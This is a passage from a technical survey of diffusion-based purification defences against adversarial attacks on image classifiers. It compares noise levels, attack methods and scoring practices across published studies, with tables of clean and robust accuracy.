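Nie and colleagues used far more noise on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs. At t* = 0.5, σ is about 1.7, well above the full range from black to white. Large features can survive this because averaging over a 32-by-32-pixel block, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, reduces the noise by a factor of 32, to about 0.05.

How much noise a picture tolerates also depends on what the classifier has to recognize. The table compares two tasks on the same collection, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The attack treats the purifier as leaving the picture unchanged. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

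| Task | t* = 0.4 | t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person wearing glasses? | 93.87% / 89.47% | 93.77% / 90.63% |
| Is the person smiling? | 89.78% / 55.73% | 87.62% / 59.12% |

The extra noise hardly affected clean accuracy for glasses but lowered it by two points for smiles, which are harder to classify. So the best noise level for one task doesn't reliably suit another, even with the same pictures and purifier.

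### Ordinary image damage

Adding noise can lower accuracy on pictures that nobody has attacked. It did so on average when Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. Their results by type of damage show where the loss comes from. One type, "digital" damage, includes lower contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

| Damage | No purifier | ADP without added noise | ADP with σ = 0.25 |
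|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 42.37% | 84.58% | 84.68% |
| Blur | 72.74% | 73.12% | 75.52% |
| Weather | 86.23% | 86.39% | 77.98% |
| Digital | 78.83% | 78.89% | 73.42% |
| Average of all 15 kinds | 71.89% | 80.49% | 77.45% |

Purification doubled accuracy on noisy pictures, but it did so equally well without added noise, so the gain came from the denoising. The effect of adding noise varied with the type of noise already in the picture. It lowered accuracy from 91.43% to 84.87% on pictures with Gaussian noise, which the score network could already remove. It raised accuracy from 71.26% to 84.08% on pictures with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Impulse noise differs from the noise used to train the network, and covering it with Gaussian noise probably makes the picture more like those the network was trained on.

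The largest losses came from fog and low contrast. With σ = 0.25, accuracy was 62.99% on foggy pictures, compared with 87.94% for the classifier alone, and 48.04% on low-contrast pictures, compared with 75.21%. The reason may be that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixel values, so the same σ hides more of what remains. This is likelier than the explanation Yoon and colleagues give, the unlimited size of such changes, which would explain why the noise fails to help but not why it lowers accuracy so much. The noise-trained classifier of Cohen and colleagues also did poorly in this comparison, with 56.89% on fog and 45.13% on low contrast.

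Reducing the noise to σ = 0.1 did not solve the problem, as average accuracy was 76.25%, slightly lower than at σ = 0.25. Nie and colleagues note a related limitation of DiffPure, which can't correct damage to an image's colours because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

### Several passes and several runs

Researchers have tried to get more robustness for the same loss of clean accuracy by spreading the noise over several passes, in each of which the purifier adds noise and then removes it. Lee and Kim found that more passes at a fixed t* raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. On ImageNet at t* = 0.2, a second pass raised robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% and cut clean accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%.

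They then varied the noise between passes and found that starting with light passes improved robustness. Their CIFAR-10 schedule has four passes at t* = 0.03, then two at 0.05 and two at 0.125, which correspond to σ of about 0.05, 0.09 and 0.21. For ImageNet, the last two passes use t* = 0.2 instead. They found the schedule by trial and offer no theory of why it works.

The table compares it with DiffPure under their gradient attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

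| Test | DiffPure | Gradual schedule |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.07% / 46.84% | 90.16% / 55.82% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 91.41% / 79.45% | 90.16% / 83.59% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.48% / 38.71% | 70.74% / 42.15% |
| House numbers (SVHN), 8/255 | 97.85% / 34.30% | 95.55% / 49.65% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the schedule raised robust accuracy by nine points without reducing clean accuracy. An adversarially trained classifier of the same design still did better, with 66.01%. On ImageNet, the schedule beat the adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison, the best of which reached 39.11%.

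These robust accuracies may be too high. Computing exact gradients through the full purifier takes too much memory, so Lee and Kim attacked it using gradients from shortened copies. They tried six copies on CIFAR-10, which gave robust accuracies between 55.82% and 62.73%, and reported the lowest. A better copy might lower that figure further. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it uses 470 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, compared with DiffPure's 100, and averages the results of ten runs.

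Averaging several runs recovers some of the clean accuracy lost to strong noise, because different draws of noise damage different details and the errors partly cancel. At t* = 0.2, averaging 40 runs of a single-pass purifier took 40 times the computation of one run and raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points, while robust accuracy stayed about the same.

Nie and colleagues tried drawing t* at random for each purification. With values within 0.015 of 0.1, DiffPure's average robust accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 70.64% to 72.14%, but the results varied by about as much between runs. With values within 0.025 of 0.1, robust accuracy fell to 69.21%. Clean accuracy fell slightly in both cases.

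### A different noise level for each picture or region

Clean pictures don't need purification, so a purifier could preserve clean accuracy by adding less noise to them. Yoon and colleagues tested this by choosing the noise level from the length of the score, which is usually greater for attacked pictures than for clean ones. Their purifier adds noise with σ = 0.25 if the length is above 25 and σ = 0.05 otherwise. Clean accuracy rose from 86.14% to 95.74%, almost the same as without a purifier, while robust accuracy fell from 70.01% to 69.85%.

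This appears to remove the trade-off almost entirely, but the attack in this test was not designed to evade the detector. Yoon and colleagues note that score length does not separate clean pictures from those made by an attack of theirs that fools the classifier while keeping the score small. Such pictures would receive only the weaker noise, at which ADP's robust accuracy against an ordinary adaptive attack was 6.08%.

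*Sample-specific Noise Injection for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2025) replaces the two fixed levels with a gradual adjustment that gives images with larger scores a longer diffusion time. It relies on the same signal, so an attacker has the same reason to keep the score small.

*Divide and Conquer* adds stronger noise to the regions of a picture that most influence the classifier's decision and weaker noise elsewhere. It assumes that the perturbation does most of its harm in the influential regions. Those regions also tend to contain the object to be recognized, so the denoiser must reconstruct the most important part of the picture from the least information. The weaker noise around it preserves context that can help with the reconstruction.

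### Stronger noise with guidance

A purifier can also add strong noise and then use the original input to guide the reconstruction, but this risks restoring the perturbation along with the content. Lee and Kim measured the effect of guidance on CIFAR-10, using an existing guided purifier and perturbations limited to 8/255. They compared no guidance with two kinds, one that keeps pixel values close to the input and one that preserves structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look.

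| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, purifier treated as leaving the picture unchanged | Robust accuracy, gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel values | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance raises clean accuracy by up to six points, but it lowers robust accuracy by up to 32 points under the stronger attack. This loss doesn't appear under the weaker attack. Guidance therefore trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy, much as using less noise would.

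*NADD*, from January 2026, combines stronger noise with guided reconstruction. It reports 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet and takes about one second per image, which is fast for a diffusion purifier. The accuracy is two points higher than with Lee and Kim's gradual schedule, but a gap that small means little unless the attacks are equally strong. For example, DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet, with the same type of classifier and perturbation limit, was 38.71% under Lee and Kim's attack and 28.13% under Kang and colleagues' attack.

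## Why the first robustness figures were too high

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and most early figures for purifiers fell when researchers repeated the tests with stronger attacks. The figures below are all for adversarial perturbations, mostly on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

### Gradients through many steps

An attacker who knows the whole system looks for the perturbation δ that makes

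E[L(C(P(x + δ, ω)), y)]

as large as possible. P is the purifier, C the classifier, y the true label and L the loss. The symbol ω stands for the noise that the purifier draws, and E for the average over all possible draws.

To improve δ, the attacker needs the gradient of this average with respect to each pixel value. For a purifier with 100 steps, the chain rule gives the gradient as a product of the classifier's own gradient and 100 matrices, each describing how one step's output depends on its input. Ordinary software keeps every intermediate result in memory to compute such a product, and with a diffusion model these results don't fit on a graphics card. Researchers have tried four ways around this:

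- Treating the purifier as if it left the picture unchanged, which drops all 100 matrices.
- The adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation.
- Computing gradients through a shortened copy of the purifier that removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps.
- Storing only the picture after each step and recomputing everything else when needed. This gives the exact gradient but takes more time.

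Lee and Kim compared the first three on DiffPure, using the same classifier throughout.

| How the attacker computed gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| As if the purifier left the picture unchanged | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Shortened copy | 46.84% |

The defence was the same in all three tests, so the 35-point range comes from the attacks alone. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim point out that in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. They found an even larger drop for DISCO, a purifier that predicts clean pixel values without a diffusion model. DISCO's robust accuracy was 47.18% when the attacker ignored its gradients and 0% when the attacker used them.

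Recomputing the steps can also introduce errors. Kassis and colleagues found that rounding can make software recompute a step at a slightly different diffusion time from the original. In their test on a single picture, these differences added up over DiffPure's 100 steps until the error was as large as the gradient.

The gap was bigger for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the attacked picture only as a guide. An attacker can therefore affect the result only through the guidance, but the original tests did not compute gradients through it. Those tests reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. With the missing gradients included, it was 25.78%, even though the system now took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

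Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, traced the high figures for *CLIPure* to a similar mistake. Each ascent step in *CLIPure* uses a gradient, which common software treats as a constant by default. The attacker then can't account for how a change to the input would alter the purifier's steps. When they corrected this, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.1% to 0% for the cosine variant and from 88.0% to 0% for the diffusion variant.

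### Averaging over the noise

Even an exact gradient is of limited use if it comes from a single draw of noise, because the purifier will draw different noise next time. Attackers therefore average gradients over several draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 20 draws leave about 22% of a single draw's error and 128 leave about 9%. In a test on one CIFAR-10 picture, Kassis and colleagues found that the average kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws, while earlier tests had typically used 10 to 20.

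Standard attacks designed for fixed classifiers can also work poorly against random ones. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 63.60% for DiffPure with AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, but 46.84% with a simpler attack that averaged over the noise. Relying on AutoAttack alone would have overestimated robustness by about 17 points.

Croce and colleagues describe another problem with AutoAttack, which by default returns the original picture when it fails to fool a classifier. Some developers had run it against an adversarially trained classifier alone and then passed the results through their purifier. Since the classifier withstood most of the attacks, most of the pictures that reached the purifier were clean. For one such purifier, this procedure gave a robust accuracy of 67.0%, while an attack that always returned its most damaging attempt gave 63.9%. Attacking the full system lowered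 the figure to 58.4%, slightly below the 59.4% of the classifier without the purifier.

### ADP and DiffPure under repeated tests

Yoon and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 69.71% for ADP, using an attack that treated the purifier as leaving the picture unchanged. Croce and colleagues considered this approximation unnecessary, because ADP runs a score network and a classifier only a limited number of times and the attacker can compute gradients through both. They did so, averaged over many more draws of noise, and measured a robust accuracy of 33.7% on 1,000 pictures. ADP still helped, since the classifier alone scored 0%, but it made classification 176 times slower.

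Later tests agree closely with this result. Lee and Kim measured 33.48% with WideResNet-28-10, a common image classifier, and 37.11% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. *ADBM* reports 37.65% with the larger network. Because separate teams got similar figures, a mistake in any one test is less likely to explain the fall, though a better attack may still exist.

DiffPure's history is easy to misread because different studies used different classifiers. The table separates the two networks.

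| Gradients used in the attack | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Shortened copy | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Recomputed steps | – | 45.83% |
| Recomputed steps, rounding corrected | 48.05% | – |

The top row comes from Nie and colleagues, and the next from Lee and Kim. The 45.83% comes from *ADBM*, which doesn't name the classifier for that figure but compares it with the two earlier figures for the larger network. Robust accuracy on that network therefore fell from 71.3% to 51.1% and then to 45.8%. Comparing 45.83% with Lee and Kim's 46.84% for the smaller network would miss most of the second drop.

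*ADBM* also reports that doubling the number of draws the attack averaged over gave 45.64% and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%, both within the margin of error. This kind of attack had apparently reached its limit, but the question of how to score it remained.

### One purification or many

A random purifier may lead the classifier to a different answer each time, but many tests purified each attacked picture only once and recorded whether the classifier was right. Kassis and colleagues object that a single run is little evidence of how often the classifier will get a given picture wrong, and that an attacker may be able to submit the picture again.

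*DiffHammer* (2024) proposed worst-case scoring, in which the tester purifies the attacked picture several times, typically ten, at each stage of the attack and counts it as robust only if the classifier is right every time. This can give a much lower robustness figure than single-run scoring. If a picture is misclassified after 20% of purification runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the system at least once, compared with 20% for a single submission.

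Kassis and colleagues applied this scoring to DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16, using their corrected gradients. They also tested a majority vote over many purifications as a remedy. The table gives their results on 256 images.

| Purifications | Robust accuracy, worst case | Robust accuracy, majority vote | Clean accuracy, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 89.06% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 91.02% |
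| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 92.19% |

Better gradients, as well as stricter scoring, lowered the figures. *DiffHammer* reported a worst-case robust accuracy of 36.91% under an ordinary gradient attack and 22.66% under its own specialized attack. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues obtained 17.19% and 10.16%.

Majority voting helps by removing occasional errors. If each run has a 20% chance of error, fewer than one in 100 votes over ten runs would have six or more wrong answers. But if the attacker raises the error rate to 60%, voting makes matters worse, because a vote over 128 runs would almost always return a wrong label. The 47.72% is therefore roughly the share of pictures for which the attack could not make wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Voting also takes longer. On an A100 graphics card, purification took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 seconds for 10 and 26.5 seconds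 for 128.

Clean accuracy in the single-purification setting comes from one run per picture, but for the worst-case figures an attacked picture may go through hundreds, because the tester checks several copies at every stage. A picture that purification spoils only once in 100 runs has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300, even if nobody has attacked it. Part of the gap between 89% and 17% may come from this difference in the number of runs. Clean accuracy rose by three points with voting, so some errors on clean pictures are random too. A fair comparison would score clean pictures over the same number of runs as attacked ones.

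Worst-case scoring also counts a failure at any stage as a success for the attacker, although a real attacker would normally submit a finished picture. In a separate, more realistic test, Kassis and colleagues purified each final picture 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 results was misclassified. DiffPure's robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 was 30.86%, compared with 48.05% for a single purification under a slightly different attack.

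The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the application. *DiffHammer* usually allows ten, because a login system might block a user after that many. Kassis and colleagues reply that someone trying to get past a spam or phishing filter can often try as many times as they like. For an attacker with a single attempt, the single-run figures of around 45% to 50% are more relevant. An attacker with full knowledge of the system can also run their own copy of the purifier and submit only the pictures on which the defense fails most often.

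### Does the attack steer the score model?

Kassis and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for these results. They argue that the score model is itself a neural network that an attacker can exploit. Their theorem states that a gradient attack through the diffusion purifier "optimizes the entire reverse diffusion process", so that the score model produces pictures from an adversarial distribution. They were answering defenders' argument that a purifier turns any input into a natural picture, which the classifier should then label correctly. The formula of Xiao and colleagues supports that argument for an ideal reverse process.

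The proof starts with the average probability of a wrong answer:

Q(x) = ∫ (1 − M(x̂)) p(path | x) d(path).

A path is the sequence of pictures the purifier passes through, x̂ is the last picture, and M(x̂) is the classifier's probability for the true label. For a fixed x̂, M(x̂) doesn't depend on the input x, so the derivative with respect to x acts only on p(path | x), the probability of each path given x. Kassis and colleagues conclude from this that the attack works by changing what the purifier produces and that the classifier isn't its real target.

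They then rewrite the average in terms of the random noise, whose distribution doesn't depend on x. This gives

∇Q(x) = −E[∇M(P(x, ω))],

where P(x, ω) is again the purified picture. The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by averaging gradients over many draws, and the estimate approaches the true value as the number of draws grows.

This last step is sound, given the smoothness the proof assumes, and it explains why exact gradients and enough draws matter. But it doesn't show that the score model causes the vulnerability. By the chain rule, ∇M(P(x, ω)) contains the classifier's gradient as well as the purifier's. The two formulas for ∇Q are equal, so choosing the one without the classifier's gradient doesn't show which network the attack exploits.

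Every line of the proof also holds for a purifier that only adds Gaussian noise, even though it has no score model to steer, because the distribution of its output still shifts with the input. The theorem also doesn't require a score model to contain errors. Its references to "modifying" the model's parameters are only notation, because the attack changes only the picture.

The theorem also doesn't establish how far an attack can push Q within a given perturbation limit. It removes one reason to expect gradient attacks to fail, but the evidence that they succeed comes from the experiments. To show that errors in the score model cause the failures, researchers would need a different test, such as comparing a learned score with the exact one on an artificial set of images for which the exact score is known.

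Two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers hardly improved on an ordinary one, which Kassis and colleagues see as further support. Against DiffPure with a vote over ten copies, *DiffAttack* left the same robust accuracy as the ordinary attack, 39.45%, and *DiffHammer* left 38.28%, a difference of three pictures. On ImageNet, *DiffAttack* did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving 42.21% compared with 32.81%. These results fit their account, but they would also fit any other in which exact gradients already contain what the attacker needs.

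### Smooth changes that survive purification

Ordinary attacks change each pixel value separately, which tends to produce fine speckle. Kassis and colleagues also tested smooth, low-frequency changes, which alter neighbouring pixels together, and majority voting failed almost completely against them. With a vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.73% with WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with WideResNet-70-16. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight purifications, it was 0% for all three classifiers they tried.

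They argue that the purifier's noise masks speckle more easily than smooth changes. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the denoiser probably matters more. In the earlier bell-curve example, the standard deviation was 0.01 in the direction of speckle and 0.5 in the direction of a smooth change such as brightness. An ideal denoiser keeps, on average, a share s²/(s² + σ²) of any deviation from the mean, where s is the standard deviation in that direction. At DiffPure's σ of 0.17, it keeps about 0.3% of the speckle and 90% of the smooth change.

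These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures for 8/255, because the smooth changes weren't held to that limit. Kassis and colleagues instead limited the LPIPS distance between the original and altered pictures. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. They took their threshold from earlier work that found changes below it hard to notice. Smooth changes can be larger than speckle and still go unnoticed, so their size may explain part of their success.

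The attack can still be realistic under a different limit, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within 8/255 if a larger change looks just as innocent. But the experiment doesn't show how DiffPure would perform against smooth changes of the usual size, or that purification is unusually weak against them. When Kassis and colleagues combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy was only 0.78%, so training against speckle did not help either.

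### TARO's reported resistance

Wesego and Rooshenas describe a purifier, TARO, that they report withstands these smooth changes. Like ScoreOpt, TARO moves the picture in small steps and uses a diffusion model as a guide. At each step it adds two amounts of noise to copies of the current picture and denoises both. The copy with more noise gives a coarse estimate u_c, which should keep the overall structure and lose the perturbation. The other gives a finer estimate u_f, which keeps more detail. TARO then moves the picture towards

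u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

With γ = 1, the target is the fine estimate. Most experiments use γ = 1.4, which overshoots the fine estimate and exaggerates the detail that the coarse estimate lacks. A second version, TARO-AA, adds a model of adversarial perturbations, trained on examples of attacks.

They tested both versions themselves, along with AAOpt, their own earlier purifier. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10.

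| Attack | TARO | TARO-AA | AAOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, approximate gradients | 88.27% | 86.91% | 85.12% |
| 8/255, AutoAttack through the full process | 71.09% | 87.50% | 85.54% |
| Smooth changes | – | 90.10% | 85.41% |

In the last test, a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model scored 0%. The test used 64 pictures in each of three trials. The purifier that did so well was TARO-AA, not the version that works without examples of attacks. Smooth changes computed against DiffPure and then used on TARO-AA did even less harm, leaving its robust accuracy at 94.7%.

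These figures may not hold up. Plain TARO lost 17 points when the attack followed the full process, so testing with approximate gradients had clearly overestimated its robustness. The full-process test used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found much weaker against random purifiers than an attack that averages gradients. It also covered only 128 images.

Two teams tested ScoreOpt and got very different results. Wesego and Rooshenas measured a robust accuracy of 74.22% with their full-process attack. *ADBM* reports 13.28% at the same limit, although with the larger classifier and possibly different settings. Those differences alone can't easily explain a gap of 61 points. If Wesego and Rooshenas's attack was too weak against ScoreOpt, it may also have been too weak against TARO.

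It is also unclear how TARO-AA could remove smooth changes so reliably, since they resemble natural variation and its perturbation model learned from other attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas checked one possible cause of misleading gradients. Their purifier normally treats its target as fixed when it computes a step, and without this shortcut plain TARO still scored 86.51% under the approximate attack. This makes the shortcut a less likely explanation for the result, but the check is no substitute for an attack that averages exact gradients over many draws.

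### Comparison with adversarial training

In the first tests of DiffPure, purification appeared more robust than adversarial training at 8/255, but re-tests reversed this. The table compares several defences on CIFAR-10, all with WideResNet-70-16. The figures come from *ADBM*, which describes the purifier that learns to turn attacked pictures with added noise back into clean ones. In the last column, the attack is limited by the sum of all the changes to pixel values instead of the largest one.

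| Defence | Clean accuracy | Largest change 8/255 | Euclidean length 1 | Sum of changes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, four networks | 88.5–93.3% | 64.3–70.7% | 27.6–32.3% | 8.3–12.1% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% | 49.6% |

DiffPure's 42.2% is lower than the earlier 45.83% because this test used five deterministic denoising steps instead of 100 random ones. The four adversarially trained networks date from 2020 to 2023, and the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28%, so the gap at 8/255 is probably wider than the table shows.

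Adversarially trained networks always give the same output for the same picture, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. Their robustness figures therefore already account for repeated attempts. If attackers have unlimited attempts, the fairest DiffPure figure to compare with them is closer to 17% than to 46%.

Purification does better than adversarial training when the attack uses a different kind of perturbation from those used in training. All four networks had trained only on perturbations limited by their largest change, and they scored far below both purifiers in the other two columns. A developer who knows the type of attack in advance can avoid much of this loss by training against it. At a Euclidean limit of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 82.97% for DiffPure with the larger network, while the best network trained for that kind of limit scored 82.32% under AutoAttack.

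In Lee and Kim's tests on ImageNet, DiffPure appeared to match adversarial training, with a robust accuracy of 38.71% against 39.11%. Kassis and colleagues later measured 29.69% for DiffPure when it took a vote over eight purifications, and 12.11% under worst-case scoring, although they used a different classifier.

In all these comparisons, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. *ADBM* argues that attackers who can only query the system, or who compute perturbations on another model, are more realistic. Against four such attacks on house-number pictures, the best adversarially trained classifier scored between 67% and 89%. DiffPure scored between 91% and 93%, close to its 94% accuracy on clean pictures.

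Resisting perturbations computed on another model helps against an attacker who doesn't know that a purifier is present. But the perturbations in these tests were computed on the classifier without its purifier. Many purifiers use publicly available diffusion models, so an attacker who suspects a purifier could build a similar system and compute perturbations against that instead.

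## Does purification remove the perturbation or randomise the answer?

Researchers offer two explanations for the robustness that diffusion purifiers still show. One is removal: the purifier returns an attacked picture to the clean data, so little of the perturbation reaches the classifier. The other is randomness: much of the perturbation gets through, but the purifier's random draws keep the attacker from finding a direction that works for every draw. The evidence below concerns adversarial perturbations, not backdoor triggers.

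Randomness alone could protect a picture. Suppose a purifier picks one of three equally likely draws of noise, and any perturbation within the limit fools the classifier on only one of them. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who has to guess succeeds a third of the time. Submitting the same picture ten times, with a fresh draw each time, gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A majority vote over many runs would almost always be right, because only a third of the runs go wrong.

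The explanations therefore predict different results:

| Test | Removal | Randomness |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the draws, or a fixed seed that determines them | Robust accuracy stays the same | Robust accuracy falls sharply |
| The attacker submits the same picture repeatedly | Little extra success | More success with every attempt |
| The system votes over many runs | Little change | Robust accuracy rises, if each perturbation fools only a minority of draws |

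### Giving the attacker the random draws

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these tests in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. Their purifier works like DiffPure at t* = 0.1, so both its initial noise and its reverse steps are random. They attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures with perturbations of up to 8/255, using exact gradients and 20 steps. In the ordinary setting, the attacker averaged gradients over ten draws of the purifier's noise. In the others, the attacker also knew some or all of the noise the purifier would use on the final picture.

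| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise | 45.41% |
| Noise in the reverse steps | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Clean accuracy was 85.94%. A purifier that removed the perturbation would have kept most of its robustness in the last row.

A purifier with deterministic reverse steps, whose only randomness is the initial noise, lost almost all its robustness in tests once the attacker knew that noise. The version with random reverse steps lost two points. Both purifiers add the same amount of noise at the start, so if that noise removed the perturbation's effect, both should have withstood this attacker about equally well.

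The gap between 47% and 17% is probably somewhat overstated. With 200 steps and 20 draws per gradient, the ordinary attack reduced robust accuracy to 41.02%, so part of the gap came from a weak attack.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, independently ran the same kind of test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Robust accuracy was 71.9% when the attacker used one draw per gradient, 59.3% when the attacker averaged over 15 draws, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. On 200 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attack treated the purifier as leaving the picture unchanged, so exact gradients might lower the 29.5% further.

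Liu and Wei count only the robustness that remains with known noise as genuine and attribute the rest to gradient masking, which means that the defence hides useful gradients from the attacker. This goes too far. An attacker who knows the draw can choose a different perturbation for each one, while an attacker who doesn't must choose a single perturbation for all of them. In symbols,

E[max L(δ, ω)] ≥ max E[L(δ, ω)],

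where L is the classifier's loss, ω is the purifier's noise, E is the average over that noise, and each maximum is over the perturbations δ within the limit. Even a perfect attack would usually do worse without knowing the draw. In the three-draw example, the whole gap between 0% and 67% is real protection against a single attempt. The measured gap combines this protection with any failure to find the best common perturbation, and neither study separates the two.

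### Do purified pictures return to the originals?

Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked pictures further from the originals, although Nie and colleagues had described DiffPure as recovering the clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification, about 9.0 after the purifier had added noise, and 3.64 at the end. Structural similarity, on which identical pictures score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7. Random changes of the same size as the attack led to almost the same final distance on CIFAR-10 (3.60), so the increase is not specific to adversarial perturbations.

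These distances rule out the simplest removal explanation, that the purifier restores the original picture. They don't show that the perturbation survives, because a purifier could erase it completely and still end further from the original by drawing the fur or leaves differently.

A weaker version of the claim that purification removes the perturbation is that purified pictures resemble clean ones as a group. Liu and Wei tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more similar. Purification reduced the distance between attacked and clean pictures, but the distance did not track robustness. For a purifier that denoises without adding initial noise, raising the diffusion time from 0.02 to 0.15 increased the distance from 0.150 to 0.201, but it also raised robust accuracy with known noise from 3.5% to 43.0%.

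In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) moved every pixel value in a picture up or down at random by 16/255, purified the result, and compared it with the purified version of the unaltered picture. They did this with five random patterns, averaging ten purification runs each time. A value counted as purified if it never differed by more than 2/255. It counted as smoothed if it always differed by more than that and in the same direction, even though the random changes had gone both ways. The remaining values counted as sensitive.

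Their maps show many smoothed values and fewer purified ones. They conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it. This applied to simple filters and JPEG compression as well as diffusion purifiers.

The evidence on diffusion purifiers is weaker than it looks. Liu and Wei's ImageNet distance corresponds to about 10/255 per pixel value. If most of that is random, as it was on CIFAR-10, averaging ten runs still leaves an error of about 3/255, above the 2/255 threshold. All five comparisons share a purified baseline, so an error in it shifts them all in the same direction and can make a value look smoothed. The test also used random changes, which may behave differently from an attacker's.

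### How much of the perturbation gets through

With the noise held fixed, a purifier does shrink perturbations considerably. Liu and Wei measure this with the compression rate,

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where f is the purifier with fixed noise, x is a clean picture and η is a small random change. A rate of 0.2 means that a fifth of the change's length remains after purification.

They used this rate to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. Their usual CIFAR-10 purifier has a rate of 0.231, which shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to about 1.8/255. They then measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand on each purified clean picture. The predicted robust accuracy is the share of pictures on which the classifier could withstand the shrunken perturbation.

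| Purifier at t* = 0.1 | Compression rate | Predicted | Measured, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, then random denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random denoising without initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Noise, then deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The agreement is good for such a simple method. It suggests that the purifier removes more than three quarters of the perturbation's length, but the classifier is so fragile that the remainder still fools it on most pictures. Two of the three predictions are too high, possibly because the rate comes from random changes, while an attacker can look for directions that shrink less.

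Liu and Wei attribute the shrinking of the perturbation to the denoising steps, because adding the same noise sample to the clean and attacked pictures mainly shifts both together. They also find that the denoiser largely preserves changes that resemble ordinary variation, which is consistent with Kassis and colleagues' tests, where smooth perturbations succeeded.

When the purifier's noise varies, it affects the output far more than the perturbation does. Liu and Wei purified a cloud of slightly altered copies of one picture, with a radius of about 1.0. The radius shrank to 0.24 with fixed noise but grew to 3.3 with fresh noise for each copy. The noise contributed about 170 times as much variance as the alterations did.

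This makes it hard to aim an attack. Perturbations computed for two different draws had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When gradients were averaged over 15 draws, the resulting perturbation's similarity to the best direction for a given draw was still only 0.17. In Liu and Wei's model, the classifier fails once a perturbation extends far enough in the worst direction. At a similarity of 0.17, only 17% of the perturbation's length points that way, which for many pictures is too little to cause a failure.

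They checked this model on a classifier without a purifier by gradually turning random perturbations towards the adversarial direction. For most pictures, accuracy dropped abruptly at some angle, as expected under the model. They infer that wrong answers fill large connected regions near a picture instead of small scattered pockets. If so, adding a little Gaussian noise will seldom move an attacked picture out of the wrong region.

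### Training the purifier on perturbed pictures

If diffusion purifiers remove too little of the perturbation, one remedy is to train them on perturbations. Liu and colleagues do this by fine-tuning the diffusion model in a repeated cycle:

1. Add noise to a training picture, denoise it in one step, and pass the result to a classifier.
2. Compute a perturbation that raises the classifier's loss, and refine it five times.
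3. Replace the perturbation's values with random Gaussian values in the same rank order, so that the largest value stays in the same place but the overall distribution matches the noise the model expects.
4. Mix the result with ordinary noise, add it to the picture, and train the model to recover the original.

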